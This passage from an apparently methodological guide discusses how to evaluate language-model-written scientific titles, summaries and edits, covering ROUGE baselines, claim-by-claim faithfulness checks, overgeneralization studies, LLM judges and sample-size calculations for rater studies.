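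Rehman and colleagues also had one master's student pick the best of the six titles for each of 30 papers, ten from each collection. The student preferred the PEGASUS title for eight of the CSPubSum papers and for five in each of the other two groups, and chose the GPT-3.5-turbo title for four of the language technology papers. This supports the ROUGE ranking on computer science papers, though it is one person's taste.

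### How much people's titles differ

A score of 46.75 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would score. In the small comparison described earlier, three people's titles for ten papers scored 27–41% on ROUGE-1, below PEGASUS's 51%. Their titles scored 35–40% when compared with one another, so they were no closer to each other than to the authors' titles.

PEGASUS's titles were also more similar to the three people's titles (42% on average) than those titles were to one another (38%). Models trained on many titles tend to produce a typical title from the main terms in the abstract, while people add choices of their own. For a paper on milling dental crowns and bridges, the authors' title had 13 words and one of the three people wrote a title with 35.

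People's titles also score lower because they take fewer of their words from the abstract. Chen and Eger (2022), in *Transformers Go for the LOLs*, found that 57–61% of the content words in authors' titles also appear in the abstract, compared with 64–67% for titles from ChatGPT and a version of BART. They suggest that authors also draw on the rest of the paper. A model that reads only the abstract can reproduce words from elsewhere in the paper only by luck or memory. Authors' titles would probably also score lower than PEGASUS's on entity precision, so a tester should compute that score for the published titles too before treating 93% as a warning sign.

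Chen and Eger's human judges often picked the author's title as the worst of a set. They also picked it as the best more often than any competing title, except when the set included one from ChatGPT. So some authors write excellent titles and others write poor or obscure ones, and a title test may use either kind as its reference.

In the title study, Rehman and colleagues report separate human scores for ten papers from each of their three collections, but the three tables are almost identical, with most scores matching to the second decimal place. Different papers can't produce such similar scores by chance, so at least two of the tables must be mistakes. The human range therefore comes from ten papers, not thirty, and we can't tell which ten.

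One of the printed examples also seems to mix up two papers. The author's title is about a parallel algorithm for Poisson disk sampling, a way of spreading points evenly. The PEGASUS title and all three people's titles describe a three-stage process for solving design problems, so they almost certainly came from a different abstract.

If that example is one of the ten scored papers, a reader can estimate its effect by calculating ROUGE-1 for the printed titles and removing those scores from the averages.

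| Compared with the author's title | Ten papers | Mismatched paper | Other nine papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 39.3 | 14.8 | 42.0 |
| Second person | 27.2 | 12.1 | 28.9 |
| Third person | 41.5 | 0.0 | 46.1 |
| PEGASUS-large | 51.2 | 21.4 | 54.5 |

The human range rises to 29–46%, but PEGASUS also scores higher, so the conclusion still holds. In the same table, PEGASUS scored 21% for a title about a completely different study, just by sharing "a", "for" and "the" with the original title, so even an unrelated title can have a ROUGE-1 score well above zero.

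### What readers preferred

Asking readers to judge titles avoids comparing against a single reference title, but the results depend on how the question is designed. Rehman and colleagues had ChatGPT write titles in several styles for 30 papers, ten from each collection. They used ChatGPT-4o for the computer science and language technology papers and ChatGPT-5 for the social science papers. Nine computer science students, three per paper, rated the titles from 1 to 5 without knowing which was the author's. They then chose the best title for each paper, and preferred one of ChatGPT's for 21 of the 30.

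The comparison favored ChatGPT because each paper had five machine titles (comprehensive, catchy, funny, rhyming and plain) and only one human title. If readers had chosen at random among the six, a machine title would have won for about 25 papers and the author's title for about five. The author's title won for nine, and random choice would produce nine or more wins only about once in twenty tries.

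This doesn't show that students preferred the authors' titles either. The funny and rhyming titles were weak competitors. If students ignored them, the author's title was one of four and would win 7.5 times on average by chance. Nine wins is consistent with students liking the authors' titles about as much as ChatGPT's serious ones. A fairer test would show two titles at a time, one from each source.

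The ratings are also a check on ROUGE, because the same titles have both scores.

| Style | Computer science: ROUGE-1 | Rating | Social science: ROUGE-1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 48.0 | 4.4 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| Plain | 47.5 | 3.4 | 47.3 | 3.7 |
| Catchy | 45.8 | 4.0 | 40.6 | 3.9 |
| Funny | 18.6 | 2.8 | 25.7 | 2.3 |
| Rhyming | 13.2 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 2.8 |

Readers gave the authors' own titles an average rating of 4. In social science, the plain ChatGPT-5 titles had the highest ROUGE-1 score, but readers rated the comprehensive ones almost a point higher. In computer science, readers gave plain and rhyming titles nearly the same rating, although their ROUGE-1 scores were 34 points apart. These comparisons are rough because each group had only ten papers. This part of the study also has printing errors. For example, the funny computer science titles have a ROUGE-2 score of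 28.2, well above their ROUGE-1 score, which is impossible for ordinary titles.

A larger comparison did use pairs. Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026), in *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, showed 21 researchers 50 medical abstracts, each with the published title and one by ChatGPT-4.0 in random order. They did not tell the raters that a machine had written any of the titles. The raters chose ChatGPT's title in 61.8% of 1,049 judgments. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave its titles 7.9 for matching the abstract and 7.1 for appeal, compared with 6.7 on both for the published titles.

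Two of the 21 raters have the same initials, city and field as two of the study's three authors, who would have known what the study was about. Even if these raters were the authors and always chose ChatGPT's title, the other 19 would still have chosen it in 548 of 949 judgments (57.7%), so the preference probably doesn't depend on them. It may depend on the age of the published titles, which all come from 2000, and Sebo and colleagues acknowledge that tastes may have changed since then. Many of the raters also worked outside medicine, in fields such as library science and the arts, and a title that spells everything out may help them more than it helps a specialist.

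### Longer titles, more colons and what they do to search

ChatGPT's medical titles differed from the authors' in form as well as in appeal. Sebo and colleagues randomly chose five papers from 2000 in each of ten leading general medical journals and asked ChatGPT-4.0, in a single instruction, to write a title based on the abstract. They chose that year so that the original titles could not have been written with a language model. ChatGPT's titles had a median of 16 words, compared with 12.5 for the originals. All 50 of ChatGPT's titles contained a colon, compared with 15 (30%) of the originals.

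Counting colons slightly understates how many of the human titles have two parts. One of the 15 colons is in the name of a bacterial strain, *E. coli* O157:H7, and three other published titles have a subtitle after a full stop. So 17 of the 50 human titles (34%) have two parts, which is still far from 100%.

ChatGPT mostly used the extra words to add facts. It added or clarified the study design in 17 titles and described the people studied more fully in 17, with some overlap. Such details could help readers find a paper. A title search for "randomized controlled trial", for example, would find ChatGPT's title for a study of metronidazole in pregnancy but not the published one. However, Sebo and colleagues point out that longer titles also match more searches to which the paper is irrelevant.

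ChatGPT also dropped search terms. One published title mentions "sleep-disordered breathing, sleep apnea, and hypertension"; ChatGPT left out sleep apnea and named the cohort instead. It cut a title about preparing patients for a bowel examination from 23 words to 11 and lost "phosphate", which identified the type of enema. Many databases search abstracts too, so these omissions may have little effect on retrieval. Sebo and colleagues did not run any searches, so their argument about retrieval remains a prediction. A tester could easily check it by running the same queries against both versions of the titles and counting the relevant papers each returns.

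The effect on citations is no clearer. Several studies that Sebo and colleagues cite link short titles without colons to more citations, while others suggest the opposite. Title length also varies with subject and journal, so these links are weak evidence of what would happen if an author removed the subtitle.

### When many titles look alike

A colon does no harm in one title, but if every title in a journal had the same two-part form, readers would find it harder to tell papers apart, and authors would lose the question titles and other variations they use now. ROUGE and BERTScore cannot detect this uniformity because testers score each title against its own reference and then average the scores. To detect it, they need to measure features across the whole set, such as the share of titles with colons, the spread of lengths and the most frequent words, and compare these with real titles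 from the same field.

The share of titles with a colon varies widely by field. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, collected about 30,000 titles from 19 psychology journals over 40 years and found a colon in about 63% of them, a share that had been stable since the 1970s. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026), a study of 1.84 million articles, found an average share of only 15.4% in engineering between 2015 and 2022. A model that always uses a colon would therefore stand out far more in an engineering journal than in a psychology journal.

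Real titles have begun to change in the same direction. Between March 2023 and December 2025, the share of engineering titles with a colon was 23.9% higher than Cokyasar projected from the trend before ChatGPT's release. That increase is relative, so if the projected share was close to the earlier average, the actual share was about 19%, less than four percentage points above the projection.

If every model-written title had a colon, as in the medical test, models would have to write (0.191 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154), or roughly 4%, of all titles to account for the increase. Average title length did not change, but that is weak evidence against this explanation, because making 4% of titles 3.5 words longer would raise the average by only about 0.14 words, or 1%.

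The real share of titles that models helped write could be much higher, since authors may delete the subtitle or ask for a short title. It could also be lower, because Cokyasar had no comparison group and makes no claim about the cause. Punctuation has changed in abstracts too. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found that colon use accelerated after November 2022 in all three groups of arXiv papers they studied.

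Newer models write titles differently, so a test based only on colons will soon be out of date. Geng and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 nano and recent versions of DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in titles. In 2025, both words began to rise clearly above their earlier trend in real arXiv titles, and "via" rose both within and outside computer science. These results are consistent with authors changing which models they use, although trends in research topics could also contribute.

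The newest models in these title tests date from the second half of 2025. They are ChatGPT-5, tested on ten social science papers, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, tested by Geng and colleagues. To learn how a current model titles papers, a tester would have to repeat the comparison, preferably with at least two human titles for each abstract, and check each title's claims against the abstract.

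## Checking abstracts, conclusions and edited text for changed meaning

A title rarely makes more than one claim, so one person can check fifty titles in an afternoon. An abstract may make ten claims, and a model can get nine right but change the most important one, and the abstract will still read well. A model has to cut words to shorten a text, and a sentence usually still reads smoothly without the words that limit its claim ("in adults under 40", "may", "in this sample").

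### How a fluent summary goes wrong

Consider this invented abstract:

> We followed 412 night-shift nurses at two hospitals for a year. Among nurses under 40, napping during breaks was associated with fewer reported medication errors. We found no association among older nurses. Napping may help younger staff stay alert, but the nurses chose for themselves whether to nap.

Each sentence below could appear in a summary of it, and each changes the meaning in a different way.

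| Change | Sentence in the summary | What the abstract supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Napping was associated with fewer reported medication errors. | An association among nurses under 40 only |
| Sample turned into a general claim | Young nurses who nap make fewer medication errors. | A result for some of the 412 nurses at two hospitals in one year |
| Association turned into a cause | Napping reduced medication errors among nurses under 40. | An association, since nurses who chose to nap may have differed in other ways |
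| Hedge removed | Napping helps younger staff stay alert. | It may help |

These changes often occur together. For example, "Napping prevents medication errors" drops the age limit, generalizes from the sample and makes a causal claim.

Adding a hedge does not undo a causal claim. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) illustrates this with an invented observational study, in which "reduced" has to become "was associated with lower" and adding "may" or "suggests" would not be enough. "Napping may reduce errors" still treats napping as a possible cause, which a study cannot establish when the nurses chose for themselves whether to nap. Testers should therefore record causal wording and certainty separately. For causal wording, they can use the four-step scale in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025): no relationship (0), correlation (1), conditional cause (2)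 and outright causal claim (3). Rewording the nurses' result as "Napping reduced errors" moves it from 1 to 3.

Some of these changes follow patterns that a program can flag. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for writing systematic reviews, scans its own drafts for twelve patterns of overclaiming. They include causal verbs for observational data, advice for all cancer patients based on a study of one type of breast cancer, and claims of no difference, such as "Napping makes no difference to older nurses", from studies too small to detect one. Someone still has to compare each flagged sentence with the source.

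### Checking one claim at a time

A faithfulness check makes that comparison systematic:

1. Split the model's text into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Beside each claim, copy the passage in the source that comes closest to it.
3. Label the claim *supported* if the passage makes the same claim at the same strength, *strengthened* if the passage makes a weaker or narrower claim, and *unsupported* if the source contains nothing like it. Weakened and contradicted claims get their own labels.
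4. Count each label separately, both as a share of all claims and as the share of texts with at least one.
5. List the source's main claims and mark any that the model's text leaves out.

Suppose a model summarizes the invented abstract like this: "A year-long study of 412 nurses found that napping reduces medication errors. It also helps staff stay alert and improves their sleep at home." Of the four claims in this summary, the one about the study's size and length is supported, the ones about errors and alertness are strengthened, and the one about sleep at home is unsupported. Step 5 also shows that the summary omits the result for older nurses, which you would miss if you checked only the sentences the model wrote.

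A single score of "25% supported" would combine two different problems. Someone who knows the study will probably notice the sleep claim and delete it, but the strengthened claims are easier to miss because they resemble what the author wrote.

The two shares in step 4 can also differ a lot. Jang and colleagues had checkers read machine-written contribution lists for 50 papers. They report that 91.7% of the 223 claims were fully supported and the rest partly supported, but only 67% of the lists were free of flawed claims. If flaws occurred at random, with 4.46 claims per list and an 8.3% chance of a flaw in each, 1 − 0.917^4.46, or 32%, of lists would have at least one, which is close to the 33% observed. A reader who uses whole abstracts needs the figure per text.

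Jang and colleagues' figures are averages from two checkers, who rated 58% and 76% of the lists flawless. The checkers disagreed only about whether support was full or partial. Strengthened claims fall on that boundary, so a tester should write down examples of each label before counting starts.

### Scoring conclusions and abstracts against the published ones

Checking every claim is slow, so the largest tests instead compare the model's text with the authors' text. In *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 5,692,839 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, all with labelled sections such as background, methods, results and conclusion. Each model tested reads everything except the conclusion and writes its own, with instructions to add no new claims. They tested 15 models on 30,000 randomly chosen abstracts. A smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored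 each conclusion from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the authors' version.

| Model | Similar meaning | No contradiction | ROUGE-L | Length compared with the authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 84.6 | 0.21 | 2.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 82.0 | 0.21 | 2.3 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 80.2 | 0.20 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5 | 80.3 | 0.23 | 1.7 times |
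| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.2 | 66.1 | 0.20 | 1.8 times |

The top four models in this table are within four points of one another on meaning, although one of them is small enough to run on a good home computer. ROUGE-L separates the models even less, giving GPT-5.4 almost the same score as Llama-3.2-1B, which is 19 points behind on meaning. Either strong models write similar conclusions, or these scores are not precise enough to show the differences. The scores also depend on which model is the judge, so the 84.6 for GPT-5.4 does not mean that 15% of its conclusions contradict the authors'.

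The judge saw only the two conclusions, without the results. If the authors overstated their findings, a model that wrote a more careful conclusion would lose points. A conclusion twice as long as the authors' can also contain extra claims that the results fully support. Li and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a summary instead of a conclusion. GPT-5.4's score for meaning fell by only about one point, but its score for consistent numbers fell by 22. They note that the extra details may still be compatible with the abstract. MedConclusion could become a test of faithfulness if a tester checked each claim in a few hundred of the generated conclusions against the results section.

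Contamination is another concern. The abstracts date from 2000 to 2025 and the newest models came out in 2026, so these models had probably been trained on many of the conclusions they were asked to write.

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) set a harder compression task, giving models 218 bioengineering papers without their abstracts and asking for abstracts ready to publish. The papers are part of a larger benchmark to which 22 research groups contributed. Two measures compare each result with the published abstract, one for coverage and one for similarity of meaning. The similarity measure resembles BERTScore but compares a single embedding (a list of numbers) for each whole text. The best model scored 0.72.

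Like AcademicEval's BERTScores, that number needs a wrong abstract's score beside it. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and a strengthened claim is about the same thing as the original. MedConclusion shows how little they can separate good from bad conclusions, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 on embedding similarity there and Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.72. (The two benchmarks' scores are not comparable with each other unless they use the same embedding model.)

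### When a result for some people becomes a result for everyone

The best-known test of what summaries do to the scope of a claim is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

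- A statement about a specific group or number of people becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The past tense becomes the present, so a result from one sample sounds like a standing fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reports that two particular weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds a claim about safety.

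The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a summary with at least one such broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
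| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound larger than these counts. LLaMA 3.3's summaries were "39 times" as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but the table shows that the share containing one rose only from 20% in the abstracts to 89% in the summaries. The odds rose from 20/80, or 0.25, to 89/11, or 8.1, which is a ratio of 32 before statistical adjustment.

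The raw difference of 69 points also slightly understates the problem. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed two, but only 80 abstracts had a narrow conclusion to broaden, so it broadened 89% of those it could have. The science abstracts left much less room for broadening, because they made up 88 of the 108 abstracts, out of 200, that already contained a broad conclusion. A tester who used only the 100 science abstracts would have found little overgeneralization in any model.

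Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the abstracts. I would be more cautious, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed two.

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Claude 3.7 still broadened far fewer conclusions than ChatGPT-4o, which broadened 48.

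Peters and Chin-Yee count changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" as an error, though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. They judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. That is a reasonable standard for a summary, but a tester who cares mainly about harm should count tense changes separately from dropped patient groups and new recommendations.

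Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only recent model that improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself have prompted it, but they did not test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how models, scientists and laypeople interpret broad statements. It raises one of several possible causes of the general tendency toward broad conclusions, which is that models treat broad statements as more credible than they should.

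People also exaggerate, so the study compared the models' summaries with human ones. Experts had already summarized the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Their summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Press officers and journalists, who have more reason to make a finding sound important, might have done worse than the experts.

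The newest models in that study date from March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. The closest substitute, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in certainty instead of scope. Five models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A language model then compared each pair of sentences in both orders and picked the more certain one.

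When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. When they rewrote it as news, the figure reached 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

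These percentages include slight shifts, which people often disagree about. Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs, and agreement among them was low (0.25, where 1 is perfect). The model judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical person did, so the direction of the bias is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The two studies conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0 and recommend using it. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, as temperature 0 does, increased changes in certainty in every model. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so each result may hold only under its own conditions. Anyone relying on a temperature setting should test it on their own task.

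### Editing an author's own draft

In an editing test, the model is supposed to leave the claims in the author's draft unchanged, so testers can compare each claim with the edited version. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. A language model recorded whether the edit kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped each claim, or limited it to the settings the authors had tested.

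The results depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models softened 3–11% of claims and added almost no new qualifications. With most of the prompts that mentioned peer review, they softened 14–33%. In the main test, which asked for a paragraph that would hold up under review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. Even after three rounds of polishing, the paragraphs were no more defensive than the originals.

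Asking a model for more compelling prose can instead make claims stronger. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a small test in which models were asked to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Strict rules against overclaiming stopped the models from adding superlatives and cut the share of revisions that changed the meaning by roughly half. That share was still 60–63%, partly because the models kept removing hedges. The paragraphs were synthetic, so the exact rate may not carry over to real drafts, but authors who make such requests should expect stronger claims.

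More specific rules may help. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) includes a set of rules for keeping the strength of claims unchanged. The editor must keep every hedge and intensifier exactly as written, including "may", "suggests", "significantly" and "first", and must never reword an attempt as an achievement. Models do not always obey such rules, but a program can check the hedges and intensifiers by comparing the listed words before and after the edit.

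A model asked only to fix grammar can still change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps". The essay's conclusion stayed the same, but the reason given for it now supported the opposite conclusion.

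Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions differed more from the drafts, on average, than the students' did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. They measured the difference with embeddings, which respond to style as well as meaning. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than the instruction allowed. The paper's examples are therefore better evidence of altered meaning than its averages.

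An edit that changes a claim can also be right. Liao and colleagues had two PhD students check 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers. The students agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. Most of the warranted changes corrected overstatements. Added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked, including some by other models, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Testers should therefore record whether a claim changed and, separately, whether the evidence justified the change, since an author who asked for better grammar would want to know both.

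### Testing the checker

Reading every edit by hand is slow, so many testers ask a language model whether the meaning has changed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how reliable this is by changing one word or phrase in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". He then made a second version of each altered passage by having a model reword everything except the altered sentence. Four models compared each version with the original. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered text.

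| Checking model | Only the planted change | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Only the middle column resembles real editing, where a model changes many sentences at once. DeepSeek approved one passage even though it noticed a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Under the checklist, the models had to check each qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim, and reject any text that changed one.

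The experiment has two weaknesses. The rewording probably altered other claims too, since a review of 24 reworded passages found possible further changes in 20. The wrong approvals therefore look worse, because the checkers had more than one reason to reject those texts. The checklist may also make a checker too strict. With it, GLM accepted only 69 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed, and Kaliutau did not test it on good, complete paraphrases. Before trusting a model to check edits, a tester should give it about fifty known changes in meaning mixed with fifty harmless rewordings, then count the changes it misses and the rewordings it wrongly rejects.

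### Changes in wording and reading experience

Edits that keep every claim can still change how a paper reads. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared about 20,000 computational linguistics papers from 2020–2022 with 17,500 from mid-2023 to 2024. About 13% of the words found in both groups became significantly more or less common. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common.

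Trends like these could have other causes, so Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 papers, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used. The improved paragraphs had longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary, which fits the trend in the published papers. Twenty experts then rated pairs of original and improved paragraphs. Overall, they found the improved versions easier to understand and more exciting, but their comments about language models were often negative.

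Liao and colleagues got the opposite result with a newer model. Four PhD students read paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They rated the revised paragraphs less readable (5.05 compared with 5.75 out of 7) and their authors less certain (3.38 compared with 4.35 out of 5). Both studies are small, and the results probably differ because the model was asked to improve the prose in the other study and to protect against criticism in this one.

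Ratings like these cannot show whether an edit changed a claim, because readers who see only the edited version cannot compare it with the original. A better test would ask readers to write down the main finding and its limits, then compare their answers with the original draft. Liao and colleagues collected their readers' restatements of the main claim but did not score them.

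## Using people and language models as judges

An accurate introduction can still be dull, badly organised or unconvincing about why the study was worth doing. To check for these problems, a tester has to ask a judge, either a person or an LLM, to grade a text or choose between two texts.

### Grades and choices

Readers can grade each text on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for faithfulness, or compare two texts written for the same paper and pick the better one. Comparing is usually easier, and it avoids the inconsistency found in every grading study, where one person gives a 3 to a text that another would give a 4.

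However, a judge comparing two bad introductions still picks a winner, so the choice doesn't show whether either text is usable. Comparing every pair also takes more work, since ten systems need ten grades per paper but 45 pairwise choices. Choices suit a tester who wants to know which of two models writes better. Grades, with a written description of what each one means, are better for learning whether a draft is good enough to send to a co-author.

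### Setting up a human study

Raters should not know who or what wrote each text. In *ABGEN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to design ablation studies, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to measure what it contributes. They also hid human-written plans among the models' plans. Specialists in language processing, each the lead author of a paper at a top conference, graded the plans from 1 to 5 for importance, faithfulness and soundness.

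The machine plans were mixed with 20 published plans and 40 that two experts had written for the same papers. Out of 5, the published plans averaged 4.77, the experts' new plans 4.80, and those of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 4.11. The human plans provide a baseline for DeepSeek-R1's score, which would look excellent on its own.

The raters first graded each plan without seeing the published one, then saw it and could change their grades. This order makes raters less likely to mark down a sensible plan just because it differs from the published one. It would work equally well for introductions.

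Formatting can reveal a text's source even when the author's name is hidden. The tester should remove phrases like "Here is the introduction" from the machine text, and repair broken words and delete stray page numbers in text extracted from PDFs. Afterwards, the tester can ask raters to guess which texts a machine wrote. If they are right 90% of the time, the study was not really blind.

Raters also need to know the field. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) paid 87 people, nearly all graduate students in business and engineering, to compare machine-written abstracts with published ones. They limited each comparison to three minutes and discarded any that took under 15 seconds. This design is sensible for judging whether two abstracts match, but it would not work for a related-work section, where a rater has to notice that a famous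 paper is missing.

The plan also has to provide enough ratings. The 87 raters received 12 abstracts each, for a total of 1,044 ratings. At six ratings per abstract, that is enough for only 174 of the study's 246 articles.

### Two raters and a measure of agreement

At least two people should rate each text, because a single rating gives no sign of how much it depends on the rater. The percentage of texts on which they agree is misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

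- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters mark 100 introductions as acceptable or not. Both accept 60 and both reject 15, so they agree on 75%. One rater accepted 75 in total and the other 70. By chance alone they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5%, and both reject 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%, for a total of 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 75%.

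In Zhao and colleagues' ablation study, all four expert raters graded the same 40 plans, and kappa was between 0.71 and 0.78 on the three criteria. Given this agreement, it was reasonable to have only one expert grade each of the remaining plans. Agreement was much lower among Belem and colleagues' raters, who judged whether a paraphrase was more certain than the original and reached a kappa of only 0.25.

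With a small budget, it is often best to have more than one rater grade only a subset of the papers. If two raters' judgments of the same paper correlate at 0.4, then 100 papers with two raters each give about as much information as 200 / 1.4, or 143, papers with one rater each. The second 100 judgments add only as much information as 43 new papers would, so once the tester knows that raters agree, it is better to grade new papers than to get second ratings.

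### How many papers a comparison needs

Suppose specialists choose between a machine-written introduction and the published one for each paper. If they have no real preference, each version will win about half the time. The tester wants a false alarm in at most 5% of studies (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference (the power). If the true share of wins is p, the number of papers needed is:

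- n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a true preference of 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.1, squaring, and rounding up gives 194 papers.

| True preference | Papers needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

The number of papers matters more than the number of texts or ratings. For SciIG, Garg and colleagues had people grade 80 introductions, four versions for each of 20 papers. If readers chose between two versions for each of 20 papers, they would have to prefer the same version at least 15 times for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If they truly preferred one version 60% of the time, only about 13% of studies would find a significant preference for it.

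SciIG's raters gave grades, which need a different formula. If the difference between two versions' grades typically varies by about one point from paper to paper, the number of papers needed is (2.8 / the average difference)². With twenty papers, a study can then reliably detect a difference of about 0.63 points. In zero-shot tests, GPT-4o's introductions scored 0 to 0.44 points higher than LLaMA 4 Maverick's on the ten criteria. Detecting a true difference of 0.25 points would take 126 papers.

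Garg and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did better on most criteria, which is true in this sample, but the lead could easily be due to chance. They also say that LLaMA was better at avoiding invented citations, although both models scored 4.60.

Three of the study's authors did the grading, and each paper had only one rater. Garg and colleagues argue that the risk of bias is minimal because they were not promoting a model of their own. That is a fair point, but they wrote the prompts they were comparing, and they do not say whether they hid which model and prompt had produced each text. It does help that each rater graded all four versions of a paper, because a strict rater lowered all four scores alike.

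### Prompting a language model to judge

An LLM judge can read thousands of texts in an afternoon, so it could easily cover 780 papers. A typical prompt gives the model a role, the text, the criteria and a fixed answer format, so that a program can collect the results. In AcademicEval, Zhang and colleagues told Mixtral-8x22B, a model from 2024, that it was an expert evaluator of scientific writing. It had to pick the better of two texts on novelty, feasibility, consistency, factuality and academic style, and then overall. SciIG's judge, GPT-4o, graded one introduction at a time from 0 to 1 and justified each grade in bullet points.

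The information a judge receives matters more than the role it is given. AcademicEval's judge received the two texts but not the paper or the papers it cites, so it could assess factuality only from its training data and how plausible each text sounded. SciIG's judge had the title, abstract and details of the cited papers when it graded faithfulness, so it could at least check claims against them. Neither setup would work for judging novelty, which depends on papers outside the prompt.

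It also matters whether a judge gives its grade or its justification first. A language model writes from left to right, and SciIG's format puts each grade before its justification, so the justification can't affect the grade. Zhao and colleagues had their judge explain first. They tested several prompts and found that judges agreed more closely with people when they reasoned before grading and when they were given the published plan.

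SciIG's prompt defined only 0 and 1, the ends of its scale, so the judge had to decide what a score like 0.7 meant. It would be better to use a few grades and describe each one, for example "3 = every claim has support, but one is stronger than its source".

### Changing the order or the judge

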